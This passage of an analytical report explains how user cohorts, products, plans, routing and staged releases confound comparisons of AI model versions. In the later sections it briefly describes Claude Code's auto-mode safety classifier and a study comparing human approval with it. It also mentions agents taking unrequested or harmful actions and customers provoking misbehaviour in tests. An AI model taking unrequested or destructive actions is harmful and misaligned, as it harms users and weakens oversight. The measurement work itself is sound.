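| Learning | The same people succeed more often as the months pass | Repeated measurements of the same users |
| Selection at sign-up | Early cohorts did better in their first month than later cohorts did in theirs | First-month results for several cohorts |
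| Survivorship | People who later left had been doing worse than those who stayed | Results for former users from when they were active |

The checks on learning and selection have a complication, because the model also changes over time. Let $t$ be a user's tenure in months, $s$ the date of sign-up and $d$ the date of the conversation. Suppose success changes by $L$ points for each month of experience, by $C$ points for each month later that someone signed up, and by $M$ points for each month that passes for everyone, as new models come out. Then, apart from a constant,

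$$y = L\,t + C\,s + M\,d$$

The date of a conversation always equals the user's sign-up date plus their tenure, $d = s + t$, so the data never shows the effects of these three variables separately.

- A snapshot of one week, like the one in *Learning curves*, compares people with different tenure on the same date. It reveals only $L - C$.
- Following one cohort over time reveals $L + M$, its members' learning plus the improvement in the models.
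- Comparing the first months of successive cohorts reveals $C + M$, the change in the kind of people who join plus the improvement in the models.

For example, if success in a snapshot rises by half a point per month of tenure, people may be learning at that rate, with every cohort equally able at the start. It is also possible that nobody is learning and each monthly cohort starts half a point worse than the one before. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, and resolving it requires outside information. One option is to use data from a period when the model and the product stayed the same, so that $M$ is close to zero. Another is to have established and new users work through the same requests with the same version.

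### Records that follow users over time

Two large studies looked at more than one point in time, and they reach different conclusions about newcomers. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had a conversation in the first three months of the year, so most of the remaining users were probably new. They divided each person's days of use into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. Because each person is compared only with themselves, a difference can't result from other users leaving.

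Individual users changed little. The length of their sentences, a rough measure of message complexity, rose by 6–10%, and task completion rose by 0–2%. Changes across the whole population over the same period were about three times as large. Simple factual questions fell from 62% to 49% of conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson attribute these trends to new users whose habits differed from those of earlier users.

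Hicke and Tomlinson's sampling may have contributed to the population trend. Everyone in the sample was new in April, but by September it also included heavy users who had been returning for months, and heavy users behave differently. Sampling can't be the full explanation, though, because the same trends appear among people who were active for only one to four days, grouped by when they joined.

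In the same study, people who used Copilot on at least 26 days differed from occasional users from their first conversations. They completed more tasks and brought more professional work, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals. This creates a risk of survivorship bias, because someone who studied only the long-standing users might attribute their skill to practice, although they had most of it when they arrived. Learning seems to explain only a minor part of the difference, at least for Copilot, though completion was a shaky measure and six months is a fairly short period.

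Newcomers to Copilot raised the average sentence length and task complexity, whereas newcomers to Claude.ai brought simpler tasks and lowered the average complexity. Analysts therefore can't safely assume that later users are more casual. For Copilot, that assumption would have led them to correct the trend in the wrong direction.

The growth of non-work use on ChatGPT is the main counterexample to the idea that newcomers cause usage trends. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations on OpenAI's consumer plans. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Work messages more than tripled over the year, but other messages grew eightfold.

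Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the large fall in the share of work messages, which came during a period of rapid growth, was "primarily due to changing usage within each cohort". The share of non-work messages rose within every cohort, and among people who had joined by mid-2024 it stayed very close to the figure for all users. In their analysis, newcomers played a secondary role, though each new cohort did have a higher share of non-work messages than the last.

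However, a cohort can come to look less work-oriented because some members left, even if those who remain haven't changed their habits. People who used ChatGPT mainly for work may have stopped using it or moved to business plans, which the study excludes. Programmers may have switched to coding tools, which Chatterji and colleagues suggest as an explanation for the fall in technical help from 12% of messages to about 5%. They also found that messages per weekly active user grew in every cohort, which they attribute to better models and to people discovering new uses. But this average could also change without any individual changing their habits, because people who stop using ChatGPT are no longer counted as active users.

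Some of the change probably came from the same people doing new things. Requests for images and other media jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI added new image generation to ChatGPT, and later settled well above their old level. A new feature reaches old and new accounts at once, so its effect appears within every cohort.

The Copilot and ChatGPT results may be less contradictory than they look, since the Copilot study followed individuals for six months and the ChatGPT study followed cohorts for a year, during which their members could come and go. Even so, standardising by the date people joined would have removed much of the trend on Copilot but little of the 20-point rise in non-work messages on ChatGPT. An analyst comparing a ChatGPT model from 2024 with one from 2025 would therefore also have to group the conversations by purpose.

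## How does use differ between the API, chat and coding tools?

When programmers move from a chat app to a coding tool, the averages for both products can change even if everyone keeps using the same model version. The size of the change depends on how differently people use the two products.

### Who is behind the traffic

Most traffic on Claude.ai comes from individuals typing into a chat window. In November 2025, 46% of conversations on the free, Pro and Max plans were for work, and the rest were personal or for coursework. Some of the traffic may not come from ordinary users at all. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked into unusually heavy use in Utah and found that a notable fraction of it was possibly coordinated abuse. Conversations from Utah also handed over whole tasks much more often than average. (The team's checks indicated that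 this activity did not drive its results.)

Most Claude Code users are programmers. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of the sessions it studied. Software and data jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, and then arts, design and media. The study covers interactive sessions, in which people typically send about four prompts. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

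In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for general office work such as writing reports and preparing presentations. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work nobody wants*, about half of its use in May 2026 was business operations and text-based work. Software development was only a small share, because developers tend to use Claude Code.

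API customers are companies and developers who build Claude into their own software and pay for the amount of text it processes. About 74% of API use in November 2025 was for work. Much API use runs with no person present, for example when a program sorts incoming emails. One customer may also serve thousands of people whom Anthropic never sees, so a single company could shift the API averages by changing its instructions to Claude.

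However, the products can't be cleanly separated by whether a person is present. In its study of agents, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through the API. Claude Code also sends its requests through the API, and Anthropic includes them in its API samples. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cowork can run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is offline.

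### Automation in chat and API traffic

Anthropic's index classifies each conversation as automated or augmented. In automated use, people hand Claude a task with little discussion, or only give it feedback as it works. In augmented use, they ask it to explain something, develop a piece of work with it, or have it comment on their own work.

Appel and colleagues were the first to compare API traffic with Claude.ai conversations, using data from August 2025. They classified 77% of API transcripts as automated and 12% as augmented, while about half of Claude.ai conversations were automated. A different mix of tasks can't explain the whole gap, because automation was the more common pattern in 97% of tasks on the API but only 47% of tasks on Claude.ai.

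By November, automated use of Claude.ai had fallen to 45% and augmented use had risen to 52%, while Anthropic still classified about three-quarters of API traffic as automated. In February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly again. Anthropic reports that automation on the API fell sharply while augmentation rose only slightly. This could happen if a larger share of API records fitted neither category, as 11% did in August. Claude Code's growing share of API traffic may have contributed to the fall in API automation.

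Small changes in these shares are hard to interpret because Anthropic also changed the model that classifies conversations. Appel and colleagues classified the August Claude.ai conversations with two models. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled 49% of them automated, and the older Sonnet 3.7 labelled 45%. Anthropic then used a third model, Sonnet 4.5, for November. The fall from 49% to 45% between August and November is therefore no larger than the difference between two classifiers on the same conversations. The gap of about 30 points between the API and chat is far too large to be explained by a change of classifier.

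Automation differs from autonomy, which is how much Claude decides for itself. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In November, API traffic was more automated than Claude.ai traffic, yet Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. An analyst who used one measure in place of the other would rank the two products in the wrong order.

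### Why Claude Code sessions show more autonomy

In June 2026, Anthropic compared the autonomy of Claude Code sessions with that of chat and Cowork conversations, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average. Anthropic then grouped the conversations by their main output, such as a script, a report or a translation, to see whether Claude Code scored higher only because people use it to make different things.

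Calculations and translations leave little to decide in any product, so they get low autonomy scores, while apps, games and presentations get high ones. Claude Code's different mix of outputs accounted for about a third of the gap in autonomy scores, or roughly 0.12 points. The other two-thirds, roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more in Claude Code even when they were making the same kind of thing. Like Kitagawa's method, this calculation separates the effect of mix from the effect of rates, with types of output as the groups.

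Users delegate more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 outputs Anthropic compared. For scripts and code snippets, the gap in autonomy was 0.53 points.

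The two-thirds figure depends on how finely Anthropic divides the outputs. If people build larger websites in Claude Code than in chat, part of the apparent increase in delegation comes from the difference in the work, as in the earlier example of short scripts and large codebases. The comparison group also includes Cowork, which is itself an agent, so the gap between Claude Code and chat alone may be wider than 0.37 points.

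The products also run on different mixes of models. Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of models in this comparison, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Most of the autonomy gap, the 0.26 points mentioned earlier, remains when both products run on Sonnet, so the greater use of Opus in Claude Code can't explain most of it.

The difference in Opus's share of conversations would explain the remaining 0.11 points if the gap between the products were also 0.26 for the other models, and if Opus conversations scored about 0.25 points higher than the rest within each product. Multiplying the 44-percentage-point difference in share by 0.25 gives 0.11. Even then, the 0.25 points would not measure the effect of the model alone, because people tend to choose Opus for more demanding work and their plans affect which models they can use.

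The same shares show how a comparison between models can go wrong. Suppose an analyst pools 100 Claude Code sessions with 100 chat conversations, and every model behaves identically within each product. Opus served 54 of the Claude Code sessions and 10 of the chats, so 84% of its records come from Claude Code. Other models served 46 of the Claude Code sessions and 90 of the chats, so only 34% of theirs do. If Claude Code sessions score 0.26 points higher whatever the model, then Opus will appear to be 0.13 points more autonomous:

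$$(0.84 - 0.34) \times 0.26 = 0.13$$

Anthropic concludes that the product is probably more important than the underlying model, although the 0.26 points also reflect who chooses each product.

Anthropic's survey of users gives some evidence that the products attract different people even within an occupation. After accounting for occupation, women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 points lower. (Women made up only 12% of the respondents whom Anthropic could link to their usage.)

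The linked records could also support a better comparison, between each person's chats and the same person's coding sessions. Anthropic sampled up to 20 sessions per person across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code, for about 9,700 respondents. This comparison would control for lasting differences between people, but not for differences in the tasks they bring to each product.

### Coding moves from chat to the API

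Coding made up 40% of Claude.ai conversations at its peak in March 2025 and 34% in November. Anthropic's March 2026 report says that, since August 2025, the share of computing and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% on the API. (These must be relative changes. A fall of 18 percentage points to February's 35% would imply a share of 53% in August, when Anthropic's published figure was about 36%.)

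Anthropic attributes much of this to programmers moving their work to Claude Code, but we can't tell from the shares how many people moved. Coding's share of Claude.ai use would also fall if every programmer stayed and more casual users joined. Coding's share of API use can rise faster than the amount of coding work, because Claude Code splits one job into many small requests and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task.

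The shift has already changed the average value of a task, which Anthropic estimates from the hourly wage of the US workers who normally do it. Between November and February, the average on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90, mostly because users asked more simple factual questions and did less coding. On the API, the average has risen since Anthropic's first measurement. Both trends could occur without any change in the models.

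Moving work between products can even raise the average success rate of both. Suppose people have 1,000 sessions in a chat app, of which 400 are coding sessions that succeed 60% of the time and 600 are other sessions that succeed 75% of the time. Another 1,000 sessions run through the API, and half of them succeed. Then 200 of the coding sessions move from chat to the API and succeed as often as before. The success rate in chat rises from 69% to about 71%, and the rate in the API rises from 50% to about 52%.

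| | Sessions before | Success before | Sessions after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000 | 69.0% | 800 | 71.3% |
| API | 1,000 | 50.0% | 1,200 | 51.7% |
| Both | 2,000 | 59.5% | 2,000 | 59.5% |

When the coding sessions move from chat to the API, the success rates of both products rise, although no kind of work succeeds more often than before. Those sessions were less successful than the rest of chat but more successful than the existing API work, so they had been lowering chat's average and now raise the API's. Medical statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. If the company had released a new version in the same month, comparing versions within each product would have made the new one look better in both.

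Splitting the data by product is normally a way to remove the effect of a changing mix, but it fails here because work moved between products. The combined rate is correct in this example only because the total amount of each kind of work stayed the same. It would be safer to group the sessions by kind of work as well as by product.

Anthropic's figures for November 2025 are in the same order as the invented ones. Claude judged 67% of all Claude.ai conversations successful, 61% of software development requests on Claude.ai, and 49% of API records, though the API figure counts something different.

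### Conversations, sessions, requests and tool calls

Anthropic's studies report rates in several units. One is the tool call, a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or running a command.

| Unit | What one record contains | Anthropic's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A whole exchange in the chat app | Claude.ai samples |
| Session | A whole piece of work with an agent, over several prompts | Claude Code |
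| API request | One prompt and one response | API samples in the Economic Index |
| Tool call | One action by an agent | API sample in the study of agents |

Anthropic can't reliably link API requests to earlier ones, so it classifies each pair of prompt and response separately, even if the pair comes from the middle of a longer exchange. If someone asks for a script and receives two broken versions before a working one, the exchange counts as one successful conversation in the chat data but can count as two failures and a success in the API data. Some of the gap between the 67% success rate in chat and the 49% rate in the API may therefore come from measuring whole conversations in one and single responses in the other. Anthropic suggests that chat users also benefit because they can clarify their requests and correct mistakes.

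The problem is greater for agents because their sessions vary more in length. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts and about ten actions per prompt, so it contributes about 40 records to a sample of tool calls. About 2% of sessions average more than 100 actions per prompt. If every session had four prompts and the other 98% averaged ten actions per prompt, that 2% would account for at least 17% of all actions.

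Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents on the API and found that nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic notes that this method gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as repeated edits to files. The figure therefore measures software engineering's share of agents' actions, and it probably overstates the share of agents that do software work.

The unit can also create a difference between versions that behave identically. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something unrequested at each action, independently of what came before. The chance that a session contains at least one such action is

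$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

for a session of $n$ actions. This is about 4% for 40 actions and 33% for 400. If users gave a new version jobs ten times as long, the rate per session would rise about eightfold, while the rate per action would stay at 0.1%.

Some mistakes arise once per job, for example when an agent misreads the initial instructions. If that happens in 1% of sessions and leads to one unrequested action each time, the rate per action falls from 0.025% to 0.0025% when sessions grow from 40 actions to 400. The new version would look ten times safer per action even though the rate per session hadn't changed. An analyst needs to know how the risk accumulates before choosing whether to count actions or sessions. Reporting the rate per session for sessions of similar length would reduce both distortions.

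The sampling method seems to matter less for chat. Appel and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which sampling conversations at random gave similar results to balancing the sample across users. That finding is about how much heavy users count in samples from Claude.ai, and it may not apply to agents, whose sessions can differ in length by a factor of a hundred.

### Traffic and users that the records leave out

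Anthropic's API data covers requests that customers send directly to the company, not those sent through the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex. Appel and colleagues drew the August 2025 sample only from customers who accounted for about half of the direct API traffic. If a large company moved its requests from the direct API to Bedrock, its work would disappear from the data even if it kept using the same model.

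The expertise study of Claude Code also excludes people who use the tool inside another company's code editor, software that other developers have built on it, and "headless" runs, in which a user or a program sends one prompt and doesn't take part in a conversation. The study's findings about how people share decisions with Claude therefore don't cover non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

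Anthropic can't directly measure how long the people behind API requests have been using Claude, so an analyst can't separate newcomers from established users as in the chat data. This makes it harder to explain Anthropic's finding that humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest API tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks and supervise each step less, or approving every step may become impractical in long jobs.

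Anthropic also sees little of what happens after a response leaves the API. A person may review an action that appears fully automated, and a financial trade that Claude orders may never take place. Some of the riskiest actions in the sample, including apparent data thefts, were probably customers' own tests of the model. Customers may well run more of these tests just after a release, which would add staged misbehaviour to the data on the new version.

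## How do prices and plans decide who uses which model?

ChatGPT and Claude each have a free plan and several paid ones, the most expensive of which costs $500 a month. People who pay for a chatbot tend to use it differently from people who don't, so what each plan includes determines whose requests appear in a model's records. Companies often change what their plans include, sometimes within a day of a release.

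### Models for paying users only

Anthropic offers its Claude Fable 5 models only to paying customers. Until 19 July 2026, a promotion let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5 at no extra cost. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* that from 20 July, the company included the model in its Max and premium Team plans, while people on the cheaper Pro and standard Team plans had to buy usage credits to use it. Willison thinks competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol forced this decision, since Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. Anthropic's current terms divide the plans in the same way for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

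Charging for each use affects what people use a model for, as well as who uses it. A Max subscriber might use Fable 5 to plan a birthday party because it costs nothing extra. A Pro subscriber who buys credits has a reason to save it for work that cheaper models can't do. So when the terms changed in July, the users and tasks in Fable 5's records could have changed overnight, even though the model stayed the same.

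An invented example shows how much a paid-only launch can matter. Suppose some unwanted behaviour occurs in 3% of paying users' sessions and 1% of free users' sessions. A company launches a model for payers only, and the measured rate is 3%. It then opens the model to everyone, and free users come to make up three-quarters of the traffic. The rate is now

$$0.25 \times 3\% + 0.75 \times 1\% = 1.5\%$$

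The rate has halved even though the model hasn't changed. If the company had also adjusted the model's instructions during those weeks, it might well credit the adjustment for the drop.

The next launch causes the opposite error. Suppose the successor shows the behaviour a third less often in both groups, and the company again releases it only to paying users at first.

| Free users' share of sessions | Old model | New model |
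|---|---|---|
| 0% (paid-only launch) | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.33% |
| 75% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

On launch day, the company would compare the new model's 2.0% with the old model's latest figure of 1.5%, and the better model would look a third worse. Over a series of such releases, the rate would jump at every launch and fall over the following weeks. Observers could easily conclude, wrongly, that new models start out badly and that the company then fixes them. A behaviour more common among free users would produce the reverse pattern, with every new model looking good at first.

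Comparing both models at the same stage of release helps if the share of free users grew at the same pace after each release. Reporting the rate separately for each plan is safer. OpenAI reported rates of flattery this way when it launched GPT-5.

Some models never reach free users. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 was introduced in the chat window on 7 October 2026, with GPT-6 Sol for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and GPT-6 Luna for people on Free and the cheap Go plan. (OpenAI's guide to its models still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna for free users later that month.) Comparing Sol with Luna in chat therefore also compares people on different plans, and there are no chats between free users and Sol to help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the plan. Records labelled only "GPT-6" could also come from either model.

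### The model that payers choose

Paying users can usually choose among several models, and their choices vary with the task. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus for 51% of their use in February 2026, although Sonnet was the default. The share was 55% for computing and mathematical tasks and 45% for educational ones. Technical users may notice that Opus does better and switch to it, while students may be more careful about using up their limits. Sonnet may also be good enough for most coursework.

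These differences are fairly small, and so is the distortion they cause by themselves. Suppose computing makes up 35% of paying users' conversations, as it did of all Claude.ai conversations that month. It would then account for about 38% of Opus conversations and 32% of the rest. If a behaviour were two percentage points more common in computing than elsewhere, Opus's rate would rise by only about 0.1 points relative to the other models. In the paid-only launch example, a two-point gap between paying and free users moved the rate by 1.5 points.

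The true distortion could be much larger, though, because people may choose Opus for the harder jobs within a subject. Anthropic's figures for single occupations suggest this. On Claude.ai, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks, a gap of 22 points instead of 10. Part of the wider gap may come from plans, because these figures don't appear to be limited to paying users, and people without access to Opus can't choose it.

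API customers choose between models according to the value of the task more than chat users do. For every additional $10 in a task's usual hourly wage, Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and by 2.8 on the API. API customers pay more per unit of text for Opus, and developers can program their software to send easy requests to a cheaper model. Opus's API records therefore lean further towards high-wage work than its chat records do, so a raw comparison with Sonnet needs more correction on the API.

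### What happens when users reach a limit

Most plans limit how much a person can use a given model. When someone reaches the limit, the service may refuse further requests or pass them to another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025, describes GPT-5 as a set of models, each with a smaller "mini" version that handled further requests once a user reached a limit.

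A fallback model can build up a large usage record without any user choosing it. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant Mini the fallback for people who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.5 Instant, and left the mini model out of the menu. The mini model's records in ChatGPT therefore come from people who had already sent enough messages to reach a limit, and the main model's records exclude the messages those people sent to the fallback.

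Suppose that 900 light users send 5 messages a day, 100 heavy users send 50, and the limit is 10 messages.

| | Messages from light users | Messages from heavy users | Heavy users' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model, with the limit | 4,500 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Mini model, with the limit | 0 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Main model, without the limit | 4,500 | 5,000 | 53% |

If heavy users' messages more often led to some unwanted behaviour, the mini model would look worse than the main one even if both responded the same way to the same messages. Removing the limit would also make the main model look worse, because heavy users' share of its traffic would nearly triple.

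In August 2026, OpenAI stopped limiting free users' text chats, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). It also made GPT-5.6 Luna their default model. The two changes came together or a few days apart, so any comparison between Luna and the previous free model would also include the effect of removing the limit.

Limits still apply to the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continue on GPT-5.6 Thinking, an older and less capable model. One conversation can therefore contain replies from both models, so developers have to record which model produced each reply. If they log only one model per conversation, some of the older model's mistakes will count against the newer one.

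### Automatic routing in GPT-5

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had to pick one from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router that sent most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. According to the system card, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

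Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of people using reasoning models each day had risen from less than 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus users. Willison (2025) took the earlier figures as a sign that few people had ever used the menu to switch away from GPT-4o, the previous default.

The router is the obvious explanation for the increase, but Altman didn't isolate its effect. Curiosity about a new release may have contributed, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI was raising the limits on reasoning at the time. His figures also count people, so they don't show how many messages each person sent.

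They do show that the users of reasoning models had changed. Let $F$ be the number of free users and $P$ the number of Plus users. The ratio of free to Plus users among those who reasoned with ChatGPT on a given day was

$$\text{before: less than } \frac{0.01\,F}{0.07\,P} \approx 0.14\,\frac{F}{P} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{0.07\,F}{0.24\,P} \approx 0.29\,\frac{F}{P}$$

If $F/P$ stayed roughly constant during those days, the ratio at least doubled, whatever the number of subscribers. Anyone who compared gpt-5-thinking in real use with its predecessor, OpenAI o3, would have compared two quite different groups of people. Their requests would have differed too, because o3's users had decided that their question needed a reasoning model, and many of gpt-5-thinking's users had not.

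Routing also distorts comparisons between the models it chooses from. If the router works as intended, gpt-5-thinking gets the hardest requests, so it may fail more often than gpt-5-main even if it is better at every kind of task. Medicine has the same problem when doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, and epidemiologists call it confounding by indication.

The way the router divided requests between the two models also changed, because OpenAI kept training it on signals from real use, including when users switched models themselves, which replies they preferred, and whether answers were correct. A request that went to gpt-5-main in September might have gone to gpt-5-thinking in November. Both models' rates could then have drifted even if neither model had changed.

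OpenAI has since removed most of this routing. On 11 December 2025 it stopped switching Free and Go users to a reasoning model automatically and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, with reasoning available from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice", while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that hundreds of millions of people lost the router. When free users previously had to ask for reasoning models, fewer than 1% used them each day, so the share using them probably fell after the change, though OpenAI's release notes give no figure.

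Plus and Pro users kept automatic switching until 14 September 2026. They now set the amount of thinking with a slider, and typing "think harder" no longer moves them to a higher level. Free users have a Think button, which makes Luna reason for longer instead of calling a different model. On ChatGPT Business, a setting can still add thinking automatically to a request sent in the fast mode. Two people who send the same question to the same model can therefore get different amounts of reasoning because one has a Business account. A developer comparing versions also needs to record the thinking level.

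ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons, and Anthropic has done the same. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry from it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). This moved some of the riskiest requests from Fable 5's record to Opus 4.8's. If Opus 4.8 refused more requests in June than in May, Fable 5's launch might have been the cause.

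### Staged release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 3 September 2026, it gave access to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* (Free Press Journal) describes these organisations as business customers of OpenAI's cybersecurity platform. Business and Pro subscribers began to get access a day later (Hall, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Plus subscribers had to wait longer, and Altman apologised for the messy rollout.

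The first day's records thus came from organisations with a particular interest in security. These organisations would presumably ask about software vulnerabilities far more often than the public does, and some would try to provoke misbehaviour. A high rate of attempted break-ins on 3 September would be weak evidence of what Astra does for an accountant.

The rollout ended with different access for each plan, as of October 2026. Work, in the table, is ChatGPT's agent for longer office tasks.

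| Plan | Model in the chat window | Access to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | Luna | None |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | In Work and Codex |
| Pro | GPT-6 Sol or Astra | In chat, Work and Codex |
| Business, Enterprise | GPT-6 Sol or Astra | In chat, subject to the employer's settings |

Notebookcheck reports that at launch, Pro subscribers could send Astra 50 chat messages a week for $100 a month, or 200 a week for $200 a month. Astra's chat records therefore come from people who pay at least $100 a month, or whose employers pay. Because their messages are limited, these people probably use Astra for their harder questions and take simple requests, such as recipes, elsewhere.

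Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became available on 17 November 2026. The Russian site The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans as well as the API, with no earlier stage for selected organisations. Using the two models' first days would therefore compare security specialists with a much broader group of subscribers. Using their first weeks would still not match people on the same plans.

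Anthropic divided its users differently when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as saying that these are "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Paying customers can use Fable 5.1, but only vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences can use Mythos 5.1.

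The trained model is the same in both, so any difference between the two in real use must come from the safeguards, the users or their requests. This would make them a useful check on a method for comparing versions, because the method would be wrong if it attributed any of the difference to the model. But the check couldn't show how much the users alone contribute, because the partners get different safeguards along with their access.

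### Defaults that differ by plan

Most people keep the settings they are given, so a company can change how millions of sessions run by changing a default. When GPT-6 became available in ChatGPT, people who had selected "Latest" moved to it automatically, while those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 Sol kept it. From that day, GPT-5.6 Sol's chat records came largely from people who had deliberately chosen it.

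A default can also change by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster replies. The change unintentionally shortened the Extended setting too, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February, 25 days later. Until then, people who chose Extended got less reasoning from the same model version.

Auto mode in Claude Code is the default that most directly affects agents' records. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran most commands. In auto mode, a classifier instead checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team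 plans would start in this mode from 14 August. Users who had already set their own default kept it. Enterprise, API and cloud platform customers still had to switch auto mode on.

This change should have sharply increased the number of actions on the consumer plans that no person had approved, whatever the model. Fable 5.1 came out 18 days later and started under the new default, while most of Fable 5's record until then came from the old one. A count of unapproved actions on those plans would therefore make Fable 5.1 look much more independent than Fable 5 even if the two behaved exactly alike. On Enterprise plans, where the default hadn't changed, the same comparison would show a smaller increase or none.

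User approval had been a weak check on Claude Code's actions. Users approved 97% of its permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped those requests. Auto mode could therefore increase the number of unapproved actions while reducing the number of harmful ones.

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose auto mode themselves at that time, and those who did may have been more skilled or had safer projects. The same objection applies to Anthropic's finding that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode completed about 25% more code changes.

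A controlled study avoids this problem. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Because both judged the same commands, differences between users can't explain the gap. The testers were not working on their own projects, however, so they may have been less careful than people who are. They also became less attentive as a session went on, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. With manual approval, the rate of harmful actions therefore also depends on session length.

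The difference between plans has lasted longer than Anthropic expected. In August it planned to make auto mode the default for Enterprise and API customers within about a month. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that it would email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them.

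## Who moves to a new model or provider, and who stays?

When a company releases a new version, some users switch on the first day, some take months, and some keep the old version until the company retires it. A release therefore changes the mix of users on both the old version and the new one.

### How long users keep a model

Some of the best public evidence on who switches and who stays comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to more than 300 models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The lead author works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and most of the others work at OpenRouter. They recommend their retention figures to investors as a way to spot models that will last, so the research is not disinterested.

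OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers. The team could see which model a customer chose, when, and how many tokens were sent and received, but not what anyone wrote. The records also don't show what customers do elsewhere, so someone who leaves to buy Claude directly from Anthropic looks the same as someone who has stopped using Claude.

A model's cohort for a given month is everyone who first used it on OpenRouter that month. Retention in a later month is the share of that cohort who use the model in that month. People who skipped the months in between still count, so a retention curve can rise as well as fall.

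About 40% of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still using it in month five. The lead author's essay, *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (2025), gives slightly different figures of almost 35% at month five for Gemini and roughly 40% at month four for Claude. A much smaller share of later cohorts stayed. But the data ends in November 2025, so people who joined in September or October can't have reached month five. Any comparison with them rests on their first month or two.

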